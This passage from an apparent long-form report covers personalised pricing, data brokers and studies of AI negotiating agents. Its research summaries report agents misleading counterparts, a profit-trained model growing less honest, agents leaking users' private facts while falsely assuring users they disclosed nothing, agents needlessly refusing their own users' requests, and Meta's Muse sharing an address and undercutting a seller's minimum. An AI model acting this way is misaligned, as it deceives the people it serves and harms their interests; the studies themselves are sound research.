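|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual buyers | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Every buyer's exact limit | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| The groups that are best for buyers | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The range each buyer chooses to prove | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers, provided they can tell one seller and not another. Ali and colleagues place two shops at opposite ends of a road 2 units long. Every buyer lives somewhere along the road, has to buy from one of the shops and pays 1 per unit of distance to get there. If the shops don't know where buyers live, both charge 2, so someone who lives 0.25 from the right-hand shop spends 2.25 in total. If this buyer reveals their address only to the left-hand shop, that shop cuts its price to 0 to try to win them over. The right-hand shop can infer that a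 nearby customer has a very cheap alternative, so it charges 1, and the buyer's total falls to 1.25.

If both shops knew the address, the right-hand one could charge 1.5 and the buyer would spend 1.75. That is still less than 2.25, so with real competition full exposure can leave a buyer better off than full secrecy. But this buyer would spend 0.5 less by choosing whom to tell, and a host that shares its data with every seller removes that choice.

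Voluntary disclosure can also become less voluntary as more people disclose. *The Source of Data Value* (2026) models a platform on which some buyers disclose only because the price for anonymous buyers has gone up. They pay a personalised price that is lower than the new anonymous price but higher than they would have paid if the platform had collected no data. Krier's insurer put the customer who wanted to keep their diet private in much the same position.

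### Other people's data

Control over one's own data is worth less if other people's data reveal the same things. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example of two users of a platform that would pay up to 1 for full information about each of them. The first user values her privacy at 1/2, so she is willing to sell her data. The second values his much more, say at 5, but the two are so alike that her data reveal almost everything about him. Refusing to sell would protect almost nothing, so he sells his data for almost nothing. His data also reveal a lot about her, so she can't charge much either.

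The platform gets information worth 2 for a price close to zero, and the users lose privacy that they value at 5.5. The users agreed to every sale, so asking for consent doesn't solve the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve it either and may make it worse. They propose an intermediary that removes what each person's data reveals about others before the platform receives the data.

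Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) extend the idea to prices in *The Economics of Social Data*. In their model, a company buys data from consumers and sells them to a producer, who uses them to set prices. The company has to compensate each consumer only for the harm her own data add. When there are many consumers, each one's data add very little harm, so the company pays very little and keeps almost all the value of the information.

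In the model, if consumers look alike at the outset, the company earns most by selling anonymous data about the market as a whole, which does not let the producer charge each person a different price. Personal prices would hurt consumers more, so the company would have to pay them more for their data. Where there are recognizable groups, the company sells data by group, and prices can then differ by location, for instance. This protection depends on consumers foreseeing the harm and demanding payment for it, and someone who sets up an agent to run errands may do neither.

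These are theoretical models, and how much one person's data reveal about another varies with the subject. A host could learn from thousands of other car sales how far overdue rent tends to lower a seller's limit, but not that this seller's rent is due on Friday. Other people's data therefore probably reveal more about a person's lasting tastes and habits than about sudden needs, but they also help a host interpret any sudden need it can see.

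### AI agents that know each other's limits

The theory assumes that bargainers calculate perfectly, but language models do not. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) reports how ten recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI behave when they learn more about one another. The tests used three simulated markets: an auction, a bargain over a single item and an exchange of goods. In most tests, copies of the same model dealt with each other, each instructed to maximize its own gain.

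The experimenters kept the markets and rules the same and varied only what the agents knew. With minimal information, agents knew their own values but nothing about the other side's. Partial information added a hint, such as which goods the other side preferred or whether a mutually beneficial price existed. With full information, agents knew the other side's exact values.

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing anyone else's. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. Each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models when information went from partial to full. For Claude Opus 5.5, they fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%.

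The program still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers who knew how much buyers could pay asked for more, and buyers who knew the sellers' costs usually offered less. It is as if the owner of the hatchback asked for $990 and the buyer offered $410, with no second round in which to revise their prices. Good deals failed because the limits were known, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's theory explains such failures by the limits being private.

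The bargaining game directly tests the final offer of $999. With two messages, the first agent names a price and the second can only accept or refuse it. When GPT-5.1 played a seller who made the offer, its average share of the surplus rose from 68.8% with partial information to 97.3% with full information. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. With six messages and full information, the seller's shares in the two cases were much closer, at 74.5% and 32.6%.

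Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact information to only one side. In all ten models, an informed seller that made the only offer gained more than it did with partial information. When the buyer made the only offer, an informed seller did no better or did worse in nine of the ten. Knowing the other side's limit mainly helped the agent that made the only offer, as the theory predicts. In a smaller auction test with four models, informing only the sellers raised their share of the gains, and informing only the buyers lowered it.

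Full information sometimes made deals more common but less fair. With six messages, Grok 4.7 reached a deal 80% of the time with partial information and every time with full information. But the average fairness score fell from 0.89 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 is completely one-sided. By the same formula, selling the hatchback for $950 would score about 0.31.

In the exchange of goods, each agent began with plenty of what the other wanted, so swapping more could create more value. Full information affected the models very differently. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, because its agents found better swaps that benefited both sides. GPT-6 Sol's agents already found nearly the best swap with partial information. When they knew exact values, they made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. In markets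 that gave one agent more scope to do this, that agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the other lost 22.5 points.

The table gives total gains as a share of the maximum for some of the models that Erdogan and colleagues tested.

| Market | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
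| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange of two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Exchange of ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |

With ten goods, full information helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. With so many possible swaps, knowing how the other side ranks the goods is no longer enough to find a good one. This supports Krier's hope that agents will strike complicated deals over noise, traffic and fumes, since those deals also involve many things that people value differently.

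### Telling a mediator instead

In another experiment, Erdogan and colleagues separated finding a good deal from bargaining over it. They added a *mediator*, a third party that receives private information from both sides and proposes a deal without passing it on. The mediator was another copy of the same model, instructed to maximize the total gain. It proposed a swap, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

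The study compared the mediator with direct negotiation in 30 two-good markets, using four models. When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, the results were close to the maximum. When the agents knew those values and negotiated directly, they did worse than with partial information. When the mediator had less information, it did worse than direct negotiation because it couldn't ask questions and the agents could.

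The comparison doesn't settle who should hold the information, because the mediator also had a different goal and different rules. The mediator got its good results by seeing both sides' preferences, but one that wanted a commission might have used the same knowledge quite differently. Whether central visibility hurts people therefore depends on what the party that has it is trying to achieve. Cryptography can in principle do a mediator's job without revealing either side's preferences to anyone else.

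Controlled games like these can show that exact knowledge of limits changes prices and can make deals fail, but they leave out much of what matters in a real sale. The agents received exact values, whereas a real preference model is partly wrong. A bargainer couldn't go to a rival seller or earn a reputation for fair dealing, and no host had anything to gain from the result. The findings hold at least partly when different models play each other. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, full information reduced auction gains in all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

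### Informed agents that lie and still lose

An experiment from May 2026 suggests that today's agents often fail to take advantage of what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named a price and sent a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's was high enough. Sometimes both sides knew both limits, sometimes only one side did, and sometimes each knew only its own.

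In all five models, the side that knew more got less than half of the surplus, although theory predicts it will get most of it. A buyer run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took 68% when only the buyer knew them.

The agents' offers help to explain this. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit usually opened with a price the other side could never have accepted, then made concessions. Their ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. Informed agents opened with milder offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. They may also have had too many chances to concede. In the two-message games of Erdogan and colleagues, the informed sellers who did well made only one offer, so they had no later chance to lower it.

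Tough bargaining also worked when neither side knew the other's limit. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). As a seller, the most successful model opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions. It won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. A skilled agent can therefore get a good price without reading the other side's preference model.

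Informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* mostly misled the other side without stating a plain falsehood. One seller with a limit of $1.29, for example, presented $1.95 as a fair price. Another model rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Their averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. The agents they bargained with were slightly too trusting, but the informed agents still did worse.

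Training may remove that weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the reward. After training, buyers that knew the seller's limit moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the surplus, more than trained buyers that didn't know it. In one version, trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money on their purchases. Trained buyers and sellers both became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. The test covers only one small model, but it suggests that standard agents fail to exploit a known limit because they lack practice. A company that earns money from each sale would have good reason to train them to do so.

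## What an agent's behaviour gives away

Suppose the seller of the hatchback encrypts everything their agent knows, so that neither a host nor a buyer can read the $400 or the landlord's email. The agent still has to sell the car before Friday. It asks each buyer whether they can collect by Thursday and pay in cash, answers low offers within a minute and drops its price faster as the week goes on. It never mentions the rent or a minimum price, but an attentive buyer could guess that the seller needs money and will take less.

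*Preference leakage* occurs when a counterparty learns private information about a user's preferences that no one chose to disclose. The agent in this example obeyed its instructions and served the seller sensibly. Whenever a user's preferences visibly change what an agent does, that change is a clue to them. An agent could avoid giving clues only by treating all its users alike.

### Shopping for headphones in character

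Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, measured how much a seller can learn in this way. A buyer agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking to a seller agent for up to four rounds. The seller had five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99, and could offer up to 10% off. It had instructions not to bring up budget. A separate inference agent read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It did not see the buyer's instructions or the seller's price list, but it did see any prices mentioned in the conversation. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

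Half of the buyers received a verbal profile with no budget figure, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or a serious audiophile. The researchers had assigned each of the six profiles a budget limit: $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. The other buyers received one of these figures as their maximum budget and were told to keep it strictly confidential. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each profile and each budget, 720 in all.

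With verbal profiles, a limit $100 higher led on average to an estimate $100 higher (a slope of 1.00). With secret budgets, the same difference raised the estimate by only $21 on average (a slope of 0.21). Even with verbal profiles, individual estimates missed the assigned limit by $48 on average, and 58% came within 25% of it.

The inference agent might only have picked up phrases about money that the buyer repeated from its profile, so Alavi and Nozari rewrote the profiles to describe only people's work, homes, habits and possessions. The slope fell to 0.85. The agent might also have recognized a type of person, since buyers often introduced themselves with a line like "I'm a grad student". To test this, another copy of the model removed from the original transcripts what they revealed about the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances. The slope was still 0.93. The edited transcripts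 still showed how each agent shopped. The student's agent debated whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

| Buyer's instructions and transcript | Slope | Mean estimate, $50 limit | Mean estimate, $500 limit | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal profile | 1.00 | $88 | $510 | $48 |
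| Verbal profile, personal cues removed from transcript | 0.93 | $91 | $486 | $50 |
| Verbal profile without words about money | 0.85 | $142 | $520 | $58 |
| Secret numeric budget | 0.21 | $111 | $222 | $92 |

### Invented profiles and real shoppers

The researchers invented the spending limits in this experiment. They decided that their audiophile would pay up to $500, and a language model that read the audiophile's questions estimated about the same. The slope therefore partly reflects how well the model's assumptions about audiophiles' spending match the researchers'. A real audiophile may have just lost their job, and an agent with information only about the hobby would then give sellers the wrong impression of that person's budget.

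The wording of a profile also affects the estimate. Alavi and Nozari wrote three profiles for a buyer with a $300 limit, and the inference agent's average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. Prices in the conversation improved its estimates too. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the transcripts, the agent still ranked the six profiles correctly but put the audiophile's limit at $1,390 on average.

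Headphones are also a favourable case, because people who care about sound quality tend to ask different questions and to spend more. Someone's questions about a bag of rice probably reveal less. A model may also be unusually good at reading transcripts it wrote itself. Alavi and Nozari reply that all language models trained on dialogue play the roles they are given, so other models should leak in the same way, but they didn't test any others. Their result is good evidence that an agent's shopping can show which buyers will pay more, though the set-up probably explains much of the near-perfect match in dollars.

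### Would a better instruction help?

Alavi and Nozari argue that forbidding an agent to state particular facts, such as the user's budget, cannot stop the leak they found, because the information is spread across everything the agent asks about, compares and hesitates over. This behaviour also makes the agent useful, so the more faithfully it represents the user, the more it reveals. They conclude that any remedy has to change what the agent receives or what sellers can observe, and that either change would reduce personalization to some extent.

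The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because no buyer with a verbal profile was told to disguise how much it would pay. The low slope for secret budgets doesn't settle the question either, because those agents had only a number to hide and no personality to act out.

*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without a privacy instruction. It used invented pairs of customers who wanted the same product but had different private lives, and checked whether a second model could tell from the merchant's records which of the two an agent was shopping for. One customer wanted cheap gardening gloves after their pension fund had collapsed. The agent, a small open model, never mentioned the pension, but it told the shop's assistant that the customer had financial difficulties. In the harder version of the test, the second model picked the right customer about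 90% of the time, whether or not the agent had the privacy instruction.

Training worked much better. After He and colleagues trained the agent to behave the same way for both customers, the observer was right only about 52% of the time, little better than chance, and the agent completed more of its tasks than before. But they prove that no agent can complete a task while hiding the facts that the task requires, such as the customer's wish for *cheap* gloves. A limit price is often another such fact, since it determines which offers the agent can accept.

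Larger models have a similar problem when they choose what to click. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had six models read a private fact about a user on one website and then do a task on another. The user had told them not to reveal personal details to any website. The second site offered one option that matched the private fact, others that didn't, and a general option that worked just as well. For example, an agent that had seen the user's union membership could register for a community event through the union or as an individual. Agents chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions, and in about a third of those they then assured the user that they had disclosed nothing personal. They usually revealed the user's occupation but almost never revealed where the user banked.

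These websites were artificial, and some commercial products disclose less. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gave three commercial agents ten shopping requests full of personal details. Perplexity's Comet passed on details that the shops didn't need, but Brave's browsing agent and OpenAI's Atlas browser did not. One of the searches that included nothing unnecessary was for "glucose test strips bulk", yet anyone who sees it will suspect that somebody in the household has diabetes.

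### Reading a limit from the offers

An agent's offers can reveal its private budget even if it discloses nothing else. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice's agent, which negotiates a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the insurer from learning the budget directly. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases shrink from $250 to $100, so the insurer can guess that the offers are levelling off near $3,000.

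Rani distinguishes four kinds of leakage. Temporal leakage comes from how quickly an agent replies, trajectory leakage from the shape of the path its offers follow, concession leakage from the size and speed of its concessions, and convergence leakage from the number of rounds and how the offers settle.

To see how much an observer could learn, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three standard prediction programs on the results. The programs guessed the limit to within 5% of the range, or about $300, in 81.7% to 83.3% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time.

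The simulated agents were easy targets, however, because they all conceded by a fixed formula:

offer in round *t* = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (*t*/*T*)^α

Here *T* is the last possible round and α sets how fast the agent concedes. In the last round *t*/*T* equals 1, so the agent offers exactly its limit, which anyone who has watched until then can see. A person would rarely bargain like this, and a language model doesn't follow a formula at all. Rani's figures show only how well a program can decode a habit it has already studied, not that it could read any agent.

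Today's general-purpose models are much worse at this when they have to bargain at the same time. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated with a simulated counterpart and estimated its limit, urgency and toughness. Over ten rounds of offers and messages, the leading models' combined estimates did not improve, and some got worse.

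The same study makes a rare comparison between inferring preferences and knowing them. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible estimate of the counterpart's limit, urgency and toughness from the conversation so far and gave it to the models. For Claude Opus 4.7, this estimate closed 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal strategy, while the actual values closed all of it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate closed 18% of the gap and the actual values 71%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that knowing the other side's limit did not help their agents, so the benefit depends on the rules and the opponent. But if Zhang and colleagues' results hold more widely, someone who can read a preference model has a large advantage over someone who can only watch the agent at work.

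### Agents that simply tell the other side

Many agents also reveal limits simply by stating them. This is a failure to follow instructions or to stay loyal to the user, and better models could in principle stop doing this without becoming less useful.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built a test of this kind of loyalty. In one example, an agent selling a used car for $15,000 has orders not to reveal that the owner would take $12,000 or is keen to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, a disloyal agent names the $12,000. Under pressure it may also agree to $11,500, or remark that the owner seems "pretty motivated". This remark comes close to preference leakage because it names no figure, but the owner had expressly forbidden it. The test also checks whether agents refuse reasonable requests from their own user, so that an agent can't score well by refusing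 everything.

Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three others, including GPT-5, failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they turned down their own user's requests and seldom because they leaked anything. Li and Shi tried detailed instructions and several kinds of training, but found no method that made both leaks and needless refusals rare. They see the same difficulty in a report by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8. The company had dropped some training in business skills because it had contributed to dishonesty, and the new model turned out to be more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills by phone.)

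*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as agents for people dealing mainly with institutions such as insurers, landlords and hospital billing departments. A scripted opponent used tactics such as inventing a deadline or falsely claiming that its offer was final and there was no one to appeal to. An agent succeeded only if it reached the right outcome without exceeding its authority, accepting terms beyond the user's limit or revealing confidential information. Across 1,435 scenarios, the models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, compared with 92% for a simple program with hand-written rules.

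The models were better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. Depending on the model, they accepted a deal beyond the limit in 1% to 26% of scenarios, but told the opponent the limit in 2% to 80%. One agent, negotiating a credit from an internet provider, asked for $165 and added that its client would want at least $145. The provider paid $145. Liu's opponent always responds to a stated limit by offering exactly that amount, which is harsher than most current models would be. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the hand-written program's messages, the program's average gain fell from 70% of the best achievable to zero.

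Almost half of the agreements the models reached involved at least one breach of duty, so a completed deal is weak evidence that an agent has served its user well. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the user's limit had stayed private, because Liu doesn't count leakage through the pattern of offers.

### A keyboard, an address and $100

Meta's Muse has already produced a case outside the laboratory. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying Robb was there. Robb knew nothing about the offer, the address or the message. For another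 item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set.

These were two different failures. Robb had put his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers and had chosen "always allow" when he gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, so Muse had permission to share the address, though he had expected it to ask first. The price was a plain error, as Meta acknowledged. Neither is preference leakage in the strict sense, because Muse passed the information on explicitly. One person's experience can't show how often such things happen, but it shows that an agent sold to the general public can undercut its user's limit, as the agents in Li and Shi's and Liu's tests did.

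### What millions of transcripts could add

The buyer of the hatchback sees one conversation and will probably never learn whether they guessed the seller's limit correctly. The marketplace operator sees thousands of sales by the same agent, so it could learn how the agent tends to behave when its user is in a hurry. This matters more for agents than for people because millions of users may share an agent with the same habits, so a habit that is barely detectable in one seller's transcript may be obvious across ten thousand.

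A host that can read preference models has a further advantage because it can check its guesses against them. It could match its own users' conversations with their actual limits and train a program on the pairs, much as Rani did with simulated ones. It could then apply the program to people whose models it can't read, such as a rival host's customers who bargain with its users.

Following one person through many sales should help too, since random errors tend to cancel out. If the errors in 16 conversations were independent, averaging the estimates would cut the typical error to a quarter. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. In the headphone experiment, estimates for the student with a $50 limit averaged $88 over 60 conversations, and 600 more would not have changed that average much, although a host that knew the true limits could correct for the error. Limits also change from item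 to item and week to week.

All of this is an inference from how prediction works, and nobody appears to have tested it on a large collection of linked transcripts. Rani warns that an observer who links several negotiations by one agent might learn its limit even if the agent varies its offers at random, but the experiments treat each negotiation separately. A study by He and colleagues comes closest to a test. They prove that what an observer can learn from independent sessions grows at most with the square root of the number of sessions. For their specially trained agent, the observer's success rate rose only from about 52% after one session to about 55% after eight. They didn't repeat this with an ordinary agent, which reveals far more in each session.

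If the inference is right, sealing the preference model protects users less when the company hosting the agent also runs the platform where it bargains. Even with the encryption Meta has promised, Muse would still write to buyers on Meta's own Marketplace.

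## Data brokers and personalised prices

A buyer who wants to know how badly the hatchback's owner needs money can pay a data broker instead of reading the preference model or studying the agent's messages. Data brokers are companies that collect information about people, mostly without dealing with them directly, and sell it. If brokers' files already let sellers charge each person close to the most they would pay, preference models add little to a power sellers have had for years.

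### How a broker builds a profile

In May 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission published *Data Brokers*, a study of nine such companies. They held data on almost every US consumer, according to Hunton's *FTC issues report data broker industry recommends legislation*. One had information on more than 1.4 billion transactions, according to Research Live's *FTC calls for legislation to make data broker practices transparent*. Smartphones have since added a great deal of data, but brokers work in much the same way.

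Data brokers first need to collect data. Suppose the owner of the hatchback has a free weather app. Its developer may have built in a software development kit, ready-made code from another company that reports where the phone is and what the owner does in the app. Advertising auctions are another source. When the app has a space to fill, it sends a description of the phone to an ad exchange, typically with an advertising identifier, a rough location and the name of the app. The exchange passes this on to many possible advertisers, who bid for the space, so even the losing bidders receive the data. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the broker Mobilewalla had kept data from auctions it lost.

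At this point the phone, the owner's laptop and a supermarket loyalty card are three separate records. If the owner gives an email address at a checkout, the broker can use it to join them with near certainty. Otherwise the broker relies on probability. Two devices that spend every night on the same home network probably belong to one household, though one may be a flatmate's.

The broker then draws inferences and sorts people into segments, groups that a client can buy. Lohr's *New York Times* report on the 2014 study lists the labels "financially challenged", "diabetes interest" and "smoker in household". The owner might get the first label after looking at payday loans and starting to shop at discount stores, but the label contains no information about rent or Friday.

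Finally, the broker sells the data, often to other brokers. Mondaq's *FTC report recommends more transparency and greater consumer control* describes data passing through several layers of companies, some of which store it indefinitely. So someone who finds a mistake in one file may never learn where it came from, and correcting that file leaves the other copies wrong.

### Three sellers of location data

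In August 2022 the FTC sued the data broker Kochava over its sale of location data from hundreds of millions of phones. Each record contained a phone's advertising identifier, its coordinates and the time. According to the complaint, Kochava offered subscriptions for $25,000 on Amazon's data marketplace, with a free sample covering more than 61 million phones. Anyone could request the sample using an ordinary email address and giving "business" as the purpose. The records contained no names, but a phone that is at the same address every night usually belongs to someone who lives there.

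X-Mode collected location data through its own apps and through code in other companies' apps, and bought more from other brokers. Its customers included property and finance companies and private government contractors. For a clinical research company, it identified a group of people around Columbus, Ohio, who had visited certain medical specialists and then a pharmacy. A settlement in January 2024 barred X-Mode from selling sensitive location data of this kind.

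Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones. In December 2024 the FTC accused it of selling companies lists of people based on what it inferred about their health, religion and politics. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold location data to government agencies. X-Mode and Gravy settled without admitting the allegations, while Kochava fought its case in court.

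These cases leave little doubt that strangers could buy intimate facts about people. But the FTC did not allege in any of them that a shop had used the data to set an individual's price.

### How good the guesses are

A seller who uses a segment to set prices needs it to be accurate. In 2019 Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield published tests of more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers. Compared with choosing people at random, buying a segment improved the chance of reaching someone with the desired trait by between 0% and 77% on average, depending on the trait. If one person in five has the trait, a 77% improvement means that only about 35 of every 100 people in the segment have it.

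That can be good enough for advertising, where showing an ad to the wrong person costs a fraction of a cent. Mistakes in pricing cost more. If a dealer trusts the label "financially challenged" and offers $401 for a car whose owner won't accept less than $600, the dealer loses the car. Segments also become outdated, because a person can move in and out of financial trouble faster than brokers update their files.

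### What ZipRecruiter learned from a form

Personalised prices depend on data about the individual customer, but the best-known field experiment on them used no broker data. Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022) describes the experiment, which was run with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. The fee for small firms was $99. For about a month in 2015, the company quoted each of 7,867 prospective business customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Of those quoted $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 11% of those quoted $399.

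Before they saw a price, the firms answered questions about themselves and the job they wanted to fill, including the job's location, the type of company and the benefits offered. Dubé and Misra trained a model to predict from these answers how strongly a firm would react to price. They then calculated the most profitable single price for all firms and the most profitable price for each firm.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per prospective customer |
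|---|---|---|
| Old price | $99 | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personalised, with a $499 ceiling | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |
| Personalised, no ceiling | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |

An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit. Personalised prices would earn 86% more than the old price but only 19% more than the best single price. Part of that 19% comes from charging some firms very high prices, and capping prices at $499 reduces the gain to 8%. The margins of error are wide, though a second experiment with new customers supported the predicted gains.

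More than 60% of the firms would do better under personalised prices than under a single price of $327. In the second experiment, nearly 70% of the firms in the personalised group received a quote below the best single price. They tended to be smaller businesses. But the lowest personalised price was $126, so every firm would pay more than the old price of $99. Customers as a group also lost compared with the single price, because the firms willing to pay the most lost more than the others gained.

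CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, cites this experiment to defend personalised pricing, which it says works much like a discount for people who have shown that they are sensitive to price. That description fits the comparison with $327 fairly well, but it fits what happened to ZipRecruiter's customers less well, because the company raised its price to $249 for everyone soon after the first experiment. The move from $99 to the best single price accounts for a 55% increase in expected profit, and it required only a random test on the whole market, with no personal data.

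The model was also poor at predicting what any one firm would do. For firms left out of its training, it correctly predicted whether they would subscribe 77% of the time. Only about 23% of firms subscribed across the ten prices, so always predicting that a firm wouldn't subscribe would have been about as accurate. On this evidence, a seller can't find the highest price each customer would accept. Personalised pricing can still be profitable, because the seller needs to know only that one type of customer tolerates higher prices on average.

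Dubé and Misra think firms answered the form honestly because ZipRecruiter used the answers to match them with candidates. People have the same reason to be honest with a personal agent, so the experiment is closer to what an agent's host could do than to what a broker's client could do. Earlier studies that used the kind of demographic data brokers commonly sell had found much smaller gains. Dubé and Misra quote one estimate for Netflix that put the increase in profit at 0.8%.

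### Do shops already set prices this way?

Regulators call the practice surveillance pricing, and they have had trouble establishing how common it is. In January 2025 FTC staff published initial findings from the documents of six companies that sell pricing tools or advice. The six, which include Mastercard and McKinsey, had at least 250 clients in total. Some of their tools set prices for groups of stores. Others could track a shopper's mouse movements and abandoned carts and combine them with purchased data to determine who gets a discount. A pharmacy, for example, could leave its regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway.

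That example, like most of the staff's, described what a tool could do, not what a named shop had done. Some of the six companies objected that their tools did not set individual prices. Clients often supplied their own customer data, so brokers may matter less here than the public debate suggests. Several companies claimed their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%, but the staff had reached no firm conclusion about the effect on prices.

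Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, put it more strongly in the agency's press release, saying the findings showed that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. Ferguson, a commissioner who dissented from the release, accused the agency of rushing to meet a political deadline before the staff had done their work. The staff's caution about how often shops do this supports him on that point. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine more companies, including Uber, Walmart and major airlines, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

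Some of the better documented cases of personalised pricing use only the customer's location, which sellers can get without a data broker. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, recalls that a San Francisco reporter found cheaper rates for the same New York hotel rooms by making a web browser appear to be in Phoenix.

### The Instacart experiment

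Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study of the grocery delivery service Instacart, often comes up in the debate over personalised prices, although it found something different. In the study, a joint project with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, volunteers put the same groceries from the same store into their online carts at the same time. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 provided data complete enough to analyse, covering five stores in four cities.

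About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost from $3.99 to $4.79. For items with several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and basket totals varied by about 7%. The shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices.

Income, age, race and gender did not explain which group shoppers landed in, and neither did past use of Instacart in the tests where the researchers had asked about it. Instacart said it assigned customers to the price tests at random, without using personal data. The results fit random assignment, as in ZipRecruiter's first experiment, though a study of only 193 shoppers could have missed a small effect. Instacart acknowledged that consumer brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

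Groundwork Collaborative estimates that Instacart's price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. This is 7% of a typical annual bill, so it applies to a family that is consistently charged the highest price for a basket while another is consistently charged the lowest. If Instacart reassigns people at random for each test, most of that difference should even out.

Random tests can still do harm by making prices hard to compare, and what a company learns from them may lead it to raise prices for everyone, as ZipRecruiter did. A seller would also use them to gather the data to train a personalised pricing model. After the study caused alarm, Instacart ended the programme in late December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

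### Laws on prices and laws on brokers

American lawmakers have acted before the evidence is in. New York started by requiring disclosure. Since 10 November 2025, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm has had to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* reproduces. Each violation can cost up to $1,000, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*. A federal court rejected a free-speech challenge because the notice is "plainly factual", as The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports. Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't tell customers which data the seller used or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

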